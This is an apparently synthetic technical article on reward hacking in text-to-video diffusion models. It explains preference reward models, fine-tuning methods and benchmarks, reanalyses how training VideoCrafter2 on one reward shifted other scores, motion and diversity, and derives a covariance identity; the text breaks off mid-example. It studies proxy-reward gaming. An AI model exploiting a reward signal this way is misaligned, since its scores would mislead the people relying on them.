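# Reward hacking in video generators: how training on one reward model changes the other scores

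## Reward models and how a generator is trained on them

Text-to-video generators learn from very large collections of web footage, and their output resembles that footage. Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues (2024), in *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients*, list dull colours, poor camera angles and videos that only loosely match the prompt (the user's text description of the video) as the usual complaints. Developers therefore fine-tune the generator, as they already did with text-to-image generators, by adjusting the trained network's weights so that its outputs score higher on a reward model. A reward model is a network that takes an image or video, usually with its prompt, and outputs a number meant to predict human preference. The generator before fine-tuning is called the base model.

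The reward model's score is a measurable proxy for what people want from the output. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat the true objective as unobserved and describe how the proxy diverges from it. Early in training, a higher score usually goes with better quality. Stronger optimisation moves the generator towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's own training data, where superficial features can keep raising the score. Reward hacking occurs when the training reward rises while the quality it stands for falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

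The training reward is the score that developers fine-tune the generator to raise. A held-out score is any score they measure after training but did not use in it. A cross-reward effect is the change in a held-out score caused by training on another reward. Held-out scores are also proxies, so a fall in one suggests reward hacking but does not prove it, and a rise does not rule it out.

### How a generator turns noise into video

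Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. To train a diffusion model, a developer takes a clean video x and mixes it with random noise ε in a known proportion:

xₜ = √āₜ · x + √(1 − āₜ) · ε

The factor āₜ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as the step number t grows, so the last xₜ is almost pure noise. The network receives xₜ, t and the prompt, and learns to estimate the noise ε. To generate a video, the sampler (the procedure that produces an output from the network) starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the network estimates, and repeats this until a clean video remains. Large shapes and layout tend to settle in the early sampling steps, before fine texture does in the late ones.

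A rectified flow model replaces the noise schedule with a straight line between a clean video x₀ and a noise sample x₁:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

In a rectified flow model, the network learns the velocity x₁ − x₀, which points from the video to the noise, and the sampler follows it in reverse from t = 1 to t = 0. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that diffusion and rectified flow models can use the same update, in which the sampler adds the network's output times a step size to the current sample. A fine-tuning method devised for one kind therefore usually works for the other.

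These generators work in a compressed space because processing full-size frames would take a lot of compute. An encoder network shrinks a video into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder network turns a latent back into frames. The sampler starts from a noisy latent, removes the noise step by step, and decodes only at the end. Most reward models need the decoded frames, so running the decoder adds a lot of compute to reward training.

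### Reward models learn from choices

People compare two pictures more reliably than they grade one, so most preference datasets consist of pairs. An annotator sees two images made from the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model links such choices to scores. If the reward model gives the images A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

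P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points 0.95. Training minimises −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the dataset, which pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down until the predicted probabilities fit the choices.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to the scores of all images made from a prompt changes no prediction. The score therefore has no natural zero, and a PickScore of 22 can't be compared with an HPSv2 score of 27. Even one score can appear on two scales. The HPSv2 paper reports the score multiplied by 100, while Xue and colleagues report its later version as a fraction.

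**PickScore** takes a prompt and an image and returns one number. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built it from CLIP, a network with one encoder for text and one for images. The encoders output vectors that point in similar directions when a caption fits a picture, and the score is the inner product of the two vectors times a learned constant. They collected training data through a public web application in which users typed their own prompts, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, variants of Stable Diffusion XL and a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. The version of the dataset used to train PickScore has 583,747 training examples from 37,523 prompts and 4,375 users. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss when the user chose an image and a loss that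 pulls the two scores together when the user declared a tie.

**HPSv2** is also built on CLIP, with the same inputs, the same kind of output and nearly the same loss, but it was trained on different people's choices among different images. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 50 contractors to rank images for prompts that other people had written, and seven more to check the rankings. The prompts came from photo captions and from a public log of user prompts, from which ChatGPT had removed most of the style words. The annotators considered both how attractive an image was and how well it fit the prompt. The dataset holds 798,090 pairwise choices. Of these, 645,090 are for training, and they come from 107,515 groups of four images, since ranking four images gives six pairs. The abstract gives 433,760 as the number of image pairs, but the group sizes show that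 it is the number of images. The training images came from four generators and a set of real photographs. Xue and colleagues trained on a later version, HPSv2.1.

The **aesthetic score** comes from LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes open image datasets. It is a linear function of CLIP's image vector, fitted to ratings of single images rather than comparisons of pairs. It doesn't use the prompt, so a beautiful picture of the wrong thing isn't penalised. One of its three training sets, AVA, contains 250,000 photographs from a photography contest site, most of them rated from 1 to 10; the other two contain generated pictures and logos. LAION built the predictor to sort web images. Larger networks fitted the ratings slightly better, but LAION kept the linear one because the team thought its rankings looked best.

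All of these scores rate one image at a time. To use them on video, a developer scores individual frames and averages the results, so the reward doesn't depend on how one frame leads to the next. Prabhudesai and colleagues point out that such a reward could in principle train a generator to produce identical or incoherent frames, and they rely on the base model's pretraining to prevent this.

**VideoAlign** scores the whole clip. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the model itself VideoReward. The team generated 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts with 12 text-to-video systems, and combined them into 182,000 triplets of a prompt and two videos. Professional annotators judged each triplet separately on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, with ties allowed. The reward model is a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, with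 one output for each of these three criteria. The visual and motion outputs come before the prompt in the input sequence, so they can depend only on the video. The text alignment output comes after the prompt and depends on both. Without this arrangement, changing the prompt could change the visual score of the same video.

Liu and colleagues also extended the Bradley-Terry formula to include ties, whose probability depends on a constant θ. They set θ = 5, so two videos with equal scores tie with probability 2/3, and each wins with probability 1/6. The plain formula doesn't allow ties and tends to give different scores to videos that annotators could not tell apart.

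**ViCLIP** applies the idea of CLIP to video. It encodes a clip and a text separately and outputs the similarity between them. Its developers released it with InternVid, a dataset of more than 7 million web videos. *Advancing Video-Text Pretraining with Multi-View Captions* (2026) reports that these videos yield 234 million clips with automatically generated captions. This data includes no annotator preferences, so ViCLIP measures how well a clip matches a text but does not directly measure whether people like the clip.

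The reward model normally stays frozen during fine-tuning while the generator changes. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports that the generator's outputs then drift away from the images the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. PickScore and HPSv2 were trained on the output of generators from 2023 and earlier, so a current video model's outputs already differ from their training data before fine-tuning begins.

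### VBench and VBench-2.0

Most video studies evaluate the trained generator with VBench. Huang, He and colleagues (2023) built this benchmark because, in a single quality number, a gain in one respect can hide a loss in another. VBench has 16 dimensions, each with its own measuring tool and about 100 prompts.

| Group | Dimension | How VBench measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal quality | Subject consistency | Similarity of the subject's image features (DINO) across frames |
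| | Background consistency | Similarity of CLIP features across frames |
| | Temporal flickering | Average pixel difference between frames of static scenes |
| | Motion smoothness | Fit to the motion that a frame-interpolation model expects |
| | Dynamic degree | Amount of movement, estimated from optical flow |
| Frame quality | Aesthetic quality | LAION aesthetic score |
| | Imaging quality | Predictor of blur, noise and over-exposure |
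| Semantics | Object class | Detection of the object in the prompt |
| | Multiple objects | Detection of all the objects in the prompt |
| | Human action | Recognition of the action in the prompt |
| | Colour | Comparison of a colour caption with the prompt |
| | Spatial relationship | Rules applied to object positions |
| | Scene | Comparison of a scene caption with the prompt |
| Style | Appearance style | CLIP similarity between frames and style description |
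| | Temporal style | ViCLIP similarity between video and style description |
| Overall | Overall consistency | ViCLIP similarity between video and prompt |

Four of the five temporal dimensions reward videos that don't change or change only gently. A clip in which every frame is the same has constant features and no flicker, and an interpolation model can predict its frames without error. Huang and colleagues added dynamic degree for this reason. However, it measures the amount of movement but not its quality, so a scene that shakes or melts can score as high as a well-rendered scene of someone running. A rise in either dynamic degree or the consistency scores therefore means little without checking the other.

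VBench uses the LAION predictor to score aesthetic quality, one of its 16 dimensions. For a generator trained on that predictor, the aesthetic quality score is therefore not held out, and any total that includes it partly repeats the training reward.

VBench-2.0 measures different things from the original VBench. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *VBench-2.0* that the older benchmark mostly tested basic technical quality, in which generators had improved a great deal. The new benchmark's 18 dimensions, in five categories, cover areas such as commonsense, physical plausibility, human motion and creative composition. A generator can therefore improve on one benchmark while getting worse on the other, and their total scores are not comparable.

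### Training on a reward

The usual objective for reward fine-tuning is the expected reward minus β times a KL penalty:

J = E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(p ‖ q)

Here c is the prompt, x is an output, p is the generator's distribution over outputs for that prompt, and q is the base model's. The KL divergence is zero when p and q are the same and grows as the generator produces more outputs that the base model would rarely make. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the base model.

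The best possible generator under this objective has a closed form. Its probability for an output x is proportional to

q(x | c) · exp(r(x, c) / β)

This follows from gathering the terms of J. For a fixed prompt, J equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence of p from this distribution, so J is largest when the two coincide. If the base model makes two outputs equally often and one scores a point higher, the optimal generator makes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often with β = 1 and about 22,000 times as often with β = 0.1. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note that as β goes to zero, all the probability moves to the single output with the highest reward, assuming there is only one. They add that the penalty acts only on outputs the generator still produces, so once the generator stops sampling a region of harmless, varied outputs, no signal remains to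 bring that region back.

Developers pursue the objective, or the reward alone, in three main ways.

**Reward gradients.** The generator's denoising steps, the decoder and the reward model are all differentiable, so a developer can compute how a small change in each of the generator's weights would change the score, and adjust all the weights in the direction that raises it. VADER (Prabhudesai and colleagues) does this for video. Each pixel of each frame contributes its own derivative, but the computer must keep the intermediate results of the whole computation in memory. VADER saves memory by passing the gradient back through only the last denoising step and by decoding a random subset of the frames. It works only with a differentiable reward, and its objective is the expected reward with no KL term. Prabhudesai and colleagues present the truncated gradient as their guard against over-optimisation.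 Truncation limits which denoising steps the reward reaches directly, but does not penalise outputs for moving away from those of the base model.

**Policy gradient** methods treat the reward as a black box. The generator makes a video, the reward model scores it, and training makes the denoising steps behind high-scoring videos more likely. Training doesn't need the reward's derivative, so the reward can also come from a yes-or-no test or an object counter. To apply policy gradients, researchers describe denoising as a sequence of decisions. The state at each step is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy sample. The action is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner sample, and the reward arrives only after the last step. These choices must be partly random so that training has different outcomes to compare. A flow model's ordinary sampler is deterministic once it has its starting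 noise, so Xue and colleagues add fresh noise at each step during training.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is now the most common method of this kind. Developers first used it on language models; *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) credits a method by the name of Flow-GRPO with its first successful use on visual generation, and reports very rapid growth since the middle of 2025. For each prompt the generator makes a group of outputs, and each output's reward rᵢ becomes an advantage:

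Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose four videos score 20, 21, 22 and 25. The mean is 22, and dividing each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training applies a video's advantage to every one of its denoising steps, making the steps that led to the fourth video more likely and those that led to the first two less likely. Scores of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.25 would give the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the differences. Differences too small for any viewer to notice can therefore affect training as much as large ones.

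A further device in GRPO limits the size of each update. Let ρ be the probability of a denoising step under the current generator, divided by its probability under the version that made the sample. The update maximises the average of

min(ρ · Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − η, 1 + η) · Aᵢ),

where clip holds ρ within a narrow band around one and η is the band's half-width. Beyond the band there is nothing more to gain from making a good step likelier still. But the comparison is with the generator of a moment ago, and many small permitted updates can add up to a long journey. Distance from the base model is the business of the KL term, and practice varies on whether to include it. The standard form of GRPO has one, and so does DPOK, an earlier policy-gradient method that added it to a predecessor, DDPO, which had none. Xue and colleagues leave it out of DanceGRPO by default, because they saw little difference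 in performance without it.

**Preference pairs.** Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the generator on the annotators' choices themselves, with no reward model in the training loop. It starts from the closed form above. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, c) = β · log(p(x | c) / q(x | c)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

In the Bradley-Terry formula the prompt term cancels, as any amount common to both images does. What remains is a loss that contains only the generator, the base model and the pairs:

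−log σ(β · log(p(winner) / q(winner)) − β · log(p(loser) / q(loser)))

Minimising the loss raises the probability of the preferred video relative to the base model and lowers that of the rejected one. The loss still includes the KL penalty, through β and the comparison with q.

Calculating the probability of a finished video under a diffusion or flow model takes too much computation to be practical, so Diffusion-DPO uses the denoising error as a substitute. Flow-DPO, from Liu and colleagues' work on VideoAlign, uses the error in the predicted velocity. If the fine-tuned generator predicts the velocity for the preferred video in a pair more accurately than the base model does, the loss treats that video as more probable under the fine-tuned generator. A developer can use a reward model instead of people to choose the winner of each pair. That model's score then becomes the training reward,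 including its faults, even though no gradient passes through the reward model.

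## VideoCrafter2 trained on PickScore, HPSv2 and an aesthetic score

Prabhudesai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made an early direct measurement of how training a video generator on some rewards changes its scores on others, while testing their reward-gradient method, VADER. They fine-tuned VideoCrafter2, an openly available text-to-video diffusion model, three times with different training rewards. They then scored the base model and the three fine-tuned versions on HPS, PickScore, the aesthetic score and ViCLIP.

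The results appear on an anonymous version of the project page for reviewers, *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradient*. They are not in the team's July 2024 paper or on the public project page, which shows sample videos for the same rewards. An earlier anonymous page with the same title compares videos from a different base model, ModelScope, and has no cross-reward scores. The team did not state which prompts it used for the cross-reward scores or how many videos it generated.

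### The reward and its gradient

VADER's reward for a video is the average score of its decoded frames:

R(x, c) = (1/F) · Σ r(x_f, c)

Here x_f is one of the F decoded frames and c is the prompt. Decoding only a random subset of the frames leaves the expected value of the average unchanged. Training then changes the generator's weights θ in the direction that raises R. Because the gradient stops after the last denoising step, that direction is

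∂R/∂θ ≈ (1/F) · Σ (∂r/∂x_f) · (∂x_f/∂z) · (∂z/∂θ),

where z is the final latent. Reading the product from left to right, the first factor gives the change in each pixel that would raise the frame's score, the second translates it into a change in the latent, and the third into a change in the weights. The calculation treats the slightly noisy latent that enters the last step as fixed.

However, the same network carries out every denoising step, so a weight change computed at the last step also alters the early steps, where layout takes shape. In one experiment on the anonymous page, the team trained on HPS plus the aesthetic score and passed the gradient back through either one denoising step or ten. With one step, the reward rose from 5.05 to 5.65 over 300 training steps. With ten, it rose from 5.09 to 5.25 by training step 100 and then slipped to 5.19. One-step training changed mostly fine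 detail at first, but with longer training it also changed the content of the scene, as ten-step training had done earlier. This weakens the case for truncation as a guard against over-optimisation, because truncation delayed the larger changes but also made the net gain in reward about six times as large.

The team trained VideoCrafter2 with LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to give W + BA. The rank, the number of columns in B, limits how complicated the added change can be.

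A copy of the training code that the user QinOwen posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, shows how the team combined two rewards. For HPS plus the aesthetic score, training minimises

L = ½ · (0.15 · |10 − A| + |1 − H|),

where A is the aesthetic score and H the HPS score, with each term averaged over frames. For PickScore, the code first crops each frame to its central square. With frames of 512 by 320 pixels, the size in the training script, the outer 37% of the width has no effect on the score.

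### How the other scores changed

*Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradient* presents the scores under the heading "Reward Correlation":

| Training reward | HPS | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ViCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.2564 | 20.9231 | 5.2219 | 0.2643 |
| Aesthetic score + HPS | 0.2651 | 21.1345 | 5.7965 | 0.2622 |
| PickScore | 0.2669 | 21.4911 | 5.5757 | 0.2640 |
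| Aesthetic score + ViCLIP | 0.2511 | 20.8927 | 5.6241 | 0.2628 |

Training on PickScore alone raised HPS by 0.0105, more than the 0.0087 gain from training on HPS and the aesthetic score together. PickScore training also raised the aesthetic score by 0.35, about three fifths of the gain from training on HPS and the aesthetic score. Training on those two scores raised PickScore by 0.21, a little over a third of the gain from PickScore training.

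These changes are modest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a PickScore gain of 0.57 corresponds to a 64% chance that a person prefers the new output, and a gain of 0.21 to a 55% chance. The conversion is approximate when applied to averages over many videos.

The weights in the loss may explain why HPS rose more when it was not part of the training reward. Before training, the aesthetic and HPS terms were about equal, at 0.72 and 0.74, and according to a comment in the code, the weights were chosen because of the relative size of the two losses. But the aesthetic score could improve much more. Between the base model and the fine-tuned generator, the aesthetic term fell by 0.086 and the HPS term by 0.009, so aesthetics accounted for about 91% of the improvement in the combined loss. If the team trained the measured generator with these weights, HPS was in practice a small part of the reward,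 although it was nominally half.

PickScore and HPS have separate datasets, but the code loads both as the same size of CLIP network with the same LAION pretraining. The aesthetic predictor uses a different CLIP network from OpenAI. A change in the video that exploits a weakness of the shared pretraining could raise both PickScore and HPS without making the video any better, so HPS is not a fully independent check when it is held out and PickScore is the training reward.

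Training on the aesthetic score plus ViCLIP raised the aesthetic score by 0.40, but HPS fell to 0.2511 and PickScore fell slightly. ViCLIP also fell, from the base model's 0.2643 to 0.2628, even though it was part of the training reward. A combined reward can rise while one component falls if the other rises enough. HPS may have fallen because the videos matched their prompts less well, since HPS depends on the prompt and the aesthetic score does not. However, ViCLIP, which measures prompt match, gives that explanation little support because it fell by only about half a percent.

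ViCLIP scores fell slightly under all three rewards, so they give no evidence that the gains in PickScore and HPS came from a better match with the prompt. The July 2024 paper describes individual videos that matched their prompts better after training on HPSv2.1 and aesthetics, such as a raccoon that holds its snowball and a fox that wears its hat. However, these are selected examples, and ViCLIP may be too coarse to detect details such as a missing hat.

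### How strong the correlations are

The team concluded that PickScore and HPS have a strong positive correlation, and ViCLIP and the aesthetic score a strong negative one. The coefficients, calculated over the four generators, are 0.87 and −0.86. But with only four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed values, every coefficient between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so chance alone produces one at least as far from zero as 0.87 about 13% of the time. The four measures also form six pairs, so there are six chances for a large coefficient to appear.

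The generators are not a random sample, because the team trained one to raise PickScore and another to raise HPS. Their positions in the comparison therefore partly reflect the design of the experiment. The ViCLIP scores behind the negative correlation differ by at most 0.0021. The team reported no error bars, so it is impossible to tell whether a difference that small would appear again in a second set of videos.

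Prabhudesai and colleagues trained their published PickScore version on animal prompts with a LoRA rank of 16, and their published HPS-plus-aesthetics version on musical-instrument prompts with a rank of 8. The animal prompt file has only 24 lines. The training script that QinOwen posted also uses a rank of 16 for HPS plus aesthetics, so it does not match the published weights. If the measured generators are the published ones, the prompts, the rank or the reward could explain why training on PickScore apparently raised HPS more than training on HPS plus aesthetics did.

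The comparison with the base model is more reliable. HPS rose under PickScore training, and PickScore rose under training that included HPS, as expected if the two scores vary together across the generator's outputs. These results support a positive effect of each reward on the other score in this experiment, but not a precise estimate of its size.

The experiment also covers only light optimisation. The team pushed the scores much further on ModelScope. For prompts absent from training, the July 2024 paper reports that training on the aesthetic score raised it from 4.49 to 7.12, and training on HPS raised it from 0.24 to 0.32. The corresponding gains on VideoCrafter2 were 0.57 and about 0.01. The team did not report how the heavily trained ModelScope generators scored on the rewards they were not trained on, which would have been a harder test of the correlations.

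### Why an average of frame scores ignores motion

Shuffling the frames of a video makes it unwatchable but doesn't change the average frame score, because each frame keeps its score. Playing the video backwards doesn't change the average either.

Averaging also favors still videos. If three frames have PickScores of 20, 21 and 22, the moving clip scores 21, but repeating the best frame three times scores 22. The best frame of any clip scores at least as much as the average of all its frames, so a video in which nothing moves can always get the highest possible reward for a prompt. A generator may drift toward stillness without producing a completely still video. For example, it may avoid the awkward poses and blurred limbs that occur mid-movement if the reward model gives such frames low scores.

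The gradient of R with respect to one frame's pixels also depends only on that frame's score, so it doesn't correct jumps between neighbouring frames. The frames stay consistent because of what the base model learned in pretraining, which the LoRA update modifies but doesn't erase.

In *InstructVideo*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a video generator on image rewards and warned that too many training steps can degrade the video while the reward keeps rising. They expected reward models that evaluate a whole video to do better. In *Align-a-Video*, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat a loss of consistency over time as a risk of reward optimisation in video editing. They optimise one anchor frame and carry its features over to the other frames.

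Prabhudesai and colleagues state that the videos in their experiments did not collapse into identical or incoherent frames. Readers can check this against the motion and diversity measurements on the anonymous page.

### Motion after training

The team generated 700 videos from each model with prompts from EvalCrafter, another video benchmark, and scored them with six of VBench's tools. None of these prompts appeared in training.

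| Training reward | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness | Dynamic degree | Aesthetic quality | Imaging quality | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.9544 | 0.9688 | 0.5346 | 0.5752 | 0.6677 | 0.7997 |
| Aesthetic score + HPS | 0.9659 | 0.9734 | 0.4741 | 0.6295 | 0.7145 | 0.8167 |
| PickScore | 0.9668 | 0.9726 | 0.3732 | 0.6094 | 0.6762 | 0.7971 |
| Aesthetic score + ViCLIP | 0.9564 | 0.9714 | 0.5519 | 0.6008 | 0.6566 | 0.8050 |

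The weighted average also includes background consistency, which changed in much the same way as subject consistency. Dynamic degree has half the weight of the other dimensions.

PickScore training reduced dynamic degree by 30%, from 0.535 to 0.373. Dynamic degree is the share of videos that Huang and colleagues count as moving rather than static, so we can roughly estimate its sampling error from the 700 videos. The fall under PickScore is about six times the standard error of the difference. The fall under HPS plus aesthetics is a little over twice the standard error, and the small rise under aesthetics plus ViCLIP could easily be chance. These estimates treat the videos as independent and don't account for differences between training runs.

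The generator whose videos had the least motion also had the highest subject consistency of the four. EvalCrafter's temporal coherence score, which combines frame-to-frame error with the consistency of content and faces, rose from 55.90 to 60.75 under PickScore, 59.65 under HPS plus aesthetics and 57.08 under aesthetics plus ViCLIP. Among the fine-tuned generators, coherence was also higher where dynamic degree was lower. Reduced motion can't explain the whole gain, because training on aesthetics plus ViCLIP slightly raised coherence without reducing motion.

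EvalCrafter's motion quality score also rose after training on PickScore, from 52.89 to 54.65, although VBench measured much less movement. The score combines the amount of movement with whether a classifier recognises the action and whether the amount of movement fits the prompt. Clearer frames can make an action easier to recognise. The team took the EvalCrafter results as evidence that every fine-tuned generator outperformed the base model, but the PickScore-trained generator had a lower VBench average than the base model, 0.7971 against 0.7997. With equal weights for all six dimensions, the gap widens to 0.762 against 0.778. This generator had the highest PickScore and HPS, but was the only fine-tuned one to finish below the base model on this average.

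Training on HPS plus aesthetics had opposite effects in the two VBench tests. On EvalCrafter prompts, it reduced motion and raised consistency. On VBench's own prompts, it raised dynamic degree from the base model's 42.5 to 66.9, while subject consistency fell from 96.85 to 95.79 and background consistency from 98.22 to 96.71.

The prompts or the sampling settings could explain the reversal, but the team did not report the settings for either model. T2V-Turbo is a version of VideoCrafter2 that another team adapted to need only a few sampling steps. With four steps, its dynamic degree was also below the base model's on EvalCrafter prompts (0.477) and above it on VBench prompts (49.2). Since two differently trained generators showed the same reversal, the evaluation probably contributes to it. It is therefore still unclear how training on HPS plus aesthetics affects motion. The team did not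 report results for a PickScore-trained generator on VBench's prompts, so that generator's 30% fall has not been checked on a second set of prompts.

This kind of reversal doesn't conflict with the argument about averaging. The reward doesn't measure motion, so training can increase or decrease motion as a side effect of changing the frames. The objective tends to favor still images, but 300 training steps may not be enough for that tendency to outweigh other effects.

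The outcome is different when the reward includes motion. The team trained a separate reward model to imitate VBench's measurements, including dynamic degree, along with PickScore and HPS, and then fine-tuned VideoCrafter2 on it. Dynamic degree stayed at 0.536 on EvalCrafter prompts, and the weighted average rose to 0.8238, the highest in the comparison. VBench was no longer a held-out measure for this generator, but the result suggests that reward-gradient training does not inevitably reduce motion.

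The team also used a reward that depends on how a whole clip develops. This reward was the negative of the prediction error of V-JEPA, a network trained to predict hidden parts of a video from the visible parts. Fine-tuning Stable Video Diffusion, which animates a given image, on this reward raised subject consistency from 0.904 to 0.940 and left dynamic degree at 0.833. The base model and task differ from those in the PickScore experiment, so the comparison is only suggestive.

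### Variety between videos

Training also made videos generated from the same prompt more alike. The team generated 500 videos for each of five prompts, used the VideoMAE network to represent each whole video as a vector, and calculated how much the vectors varied.

| Training reward | Average variance | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.0037 | – |
| Aesthetic score + ViCLIP | 0.0031 | −16% |
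| PickScore | 0.0026 | −30% |
| Aesthetic score + HPS | 0.0023 | −38% |

With 2,500 videos per model, the averages should be fairly precise for these five prompts, but five prompts are a narrow basis for a general estimate. The team compared the result with earlier findings that fine-tuning for a specific purpose often reduces diversity. The loss of diversity is unsurprising because VADER's objective has no KL penalty. VBench's quality dimensions don't measure this loss because they score each video separately.

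Training on HPS plus aesthetics reduced diversity (measured as variance) the most, while training on PickScore reduced motion the most on EvalCrafter prompts. Measuring diversity is therefore a poor substitute for measuring motion, and vice versa.

The statement that no collapse occurred is correct if collapse means producing only stills or the same video each time. More than a third of the PickScore-trained generator's videos still counted as moving, and its variance was 70% of the base model's. But the share of moving videos and the variance had both fallen by about 30% after a PickScore gain of only 0.57, so these results give little assurance that longer training would avoid a complete collapse. Whether this already counts as reward hacking depends on what viewers thought of the videos, and there is no human evaluation of these generators.

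### The human study

The team asked people to judge a generator trained on HPS, but it was fine-tuned from ModelScope rather than VideoCrafter2. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw pairs of videos made from the same prompt, one from ModelScope and one from the fine-tuned generator.

| Question | Fine-tuned generator | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Which video has the higher quality? | 79% | 21% |
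| Which video matches the text better? | 61% | 39% |

Each question received 100 responses. If the responses were independent, the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 86% for quality and from about 51% to 70% for text match. People clearly preferred the HPS-trained ModelScope on quality and probably preferred it on text match, though perhaps only slightly. This confirms that HPS training improved ModelScope's output, at least on the videos they saw, and is direct evidence that a higher HPS score can go with better quality.

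The preference does not carry over to the VideoCrafter2 experiments. ModelScope started with lower scores, at 4.49 for aesthetics and 0.24 for HPS on the team's test prompts, which may have left more room for visible improvement. The study also didn't include a generator trained on PickScore, the reward with the clearest loss of motion. Participants weren't asked about motion separately, so they could prefer a sharper video that moved less. Because each participant compared one video with another, the study could not detect a loss of variety across videos from the same prompt.

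## Why raising one score moves another

Training VideoCrafter2 on PickScore also raised HPS and the aesthetic score, while the amount of motion in its videos fell. When training uses a KL penalty, the closed-form formula for the best generator gives the direction and size of the changes that training on one reward causes in other scores.

### The covariance identity

Fix one prompt, and let p₀(x) be the base model's probability of making the output x. Write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. If training on the reward R reaches its optimum, the generator makes x with probability

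p_λ(x) = p₀(x) · exp(λR(x)) / Z(λ),

where Z(λ) is the sum of p₀(x) · exp(λR(x)) over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to one. At λ = 0 this is the base model.

Let S be any other score. Its mean under the trained generator is

E_λ[S] = Σ S(x) · p₀(x) · exp(λR(x)) / Z(λ).

Differentiating with respect to λ shows how this mean responds to stronger optimisation. The exponential brings down a factor R(x), which turns the sum into E_λ[RS]. The derivative of Z(λ) divided by Z(λ) is E_λ[R]. Because Z(λ) is in the denominator, this part enters with a minus sign, multiplied by the mean of S. The result is

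dE_λ[S]/dλ = E_λ[RS] − E_λ[R] · E_λ[S] = Cov_λ(R, S).

The covariance is positive when outputs that score above average on R also tend to score above average on S. As λ grows, the mean held-out score therefore rises while its covariance with the training reward is positive among the generator's current outputs, and falls once that covariance turns negative. If S is R itself, the covariance is the variance of R, which can't be negative, so the mean training reward never falls. The covariance among the base model's outputs gives only the initial slope.

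The identity applies to outputs for the same prompt. Over many prompts, the change in the mean of S is the average of the per-prompt covariances. If two scores are both high for landscapes and low for crowds, they correlate over a mixed set of videos, but that correlation doesn't contribute to the cross-reward effect because training can't turn a crowd prompt into a landscape prompt. Bradley-Terry training of a reward model also doesn't determine how its scores compare between prompts. The coefficient of 0.87 between PickScore and HPS on VideoCrafter2 is even less like the per-prompt covariance, because it compares the averages of four generators.

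The identity simplifies if R and S are jointly normal, with standard deviations σ_R and σ_S and correlation ρ. Multiplying a normal density by exp(λR) shifts it without changing its shape. The mean of R rises by λσ_R² and the mean of S by λρσ_Rσ_S, so if R rises by k of its standard deviations, S rises by ρk of its own. With a correlation of 0.6, raising R by two standard deviations raises S by 1.2. The covariance stays constant, so S keeps rising however strong the optimisation. S can start to fall only if the distribution is not normal, for example if it includes rare outputs with a very high R and a low S.

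### Training without a KL penalty

VADER has no KL penalty, and DanceGRPO leaves it out by default, so no fixed λ describes where their training ends. It is still possible to work out the effect of one small step. Let g_R be the gradient of the mean of R with respect to the generator's weights, and g_S the same for S. A step of size α along g_R changes S by approximately

ΔE[S] ≈ α · ⟨g_R, g_S⟩,

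where the brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up. It is positive when the two gradients point less than 90 degrees apart. S then rises, at least for that step.

How training on one score affects another depends on the generator as well as on the two scores. The generator uses the same weights for every video, so a change that improves one video also alters others. In reward-gradient training, the effect also depends on how each score responds to small pixel changes. Two scores can rank finished videos in the same order yet respond to different pixel changes. They can also both respond to a pattern that no ordinary video contains. Policy-gradient methods use only the scores of finished outputs, so a correlation measured on finished videos is a better guide to their effects than to those of reward-gradient methods such as VADER.

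Both formulas describe idealised training, so they explain why a held-out score moves but can't be relied on to predict its value after training. The covariance identity assumes that the generator can represent any distribution and reaches the exact optimum, and a few hundred updates to a LoRA won't achieve that. Liu and colleagues, in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, add that training moves the generator into regions that the base model covers poorly, where the penalty restrains it only weakly, and that small discrepancies accumulate over many denoising steps. GRPO also divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group, so the effective λ differs from prompt to prompt. The gradient formula holds only for small steps, and common optimisers rescale the gradient of each weight, so the step doesn't point exactly along g_R.

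### How quality can rise and then fall

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model makes three kinds of video. Ordinary videos make up 69% of the output and have a training reward R of 0 and a true quality Q of 0. Good videos make up 30% and have R = 1 and Q = 1. The remaining 1% are exploits, which look bad to people but contain something that the reward model scores highly, so they have R = 3 and Q = −2.

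At λ = 1, the formula multiplies the share of good videos by e, or 2.72, and the share of exploits by e³, or 20.1. The three weights become 0.69, 0.815 and 0.201. Dividing each by their sum, 1.706, gives the new shares.

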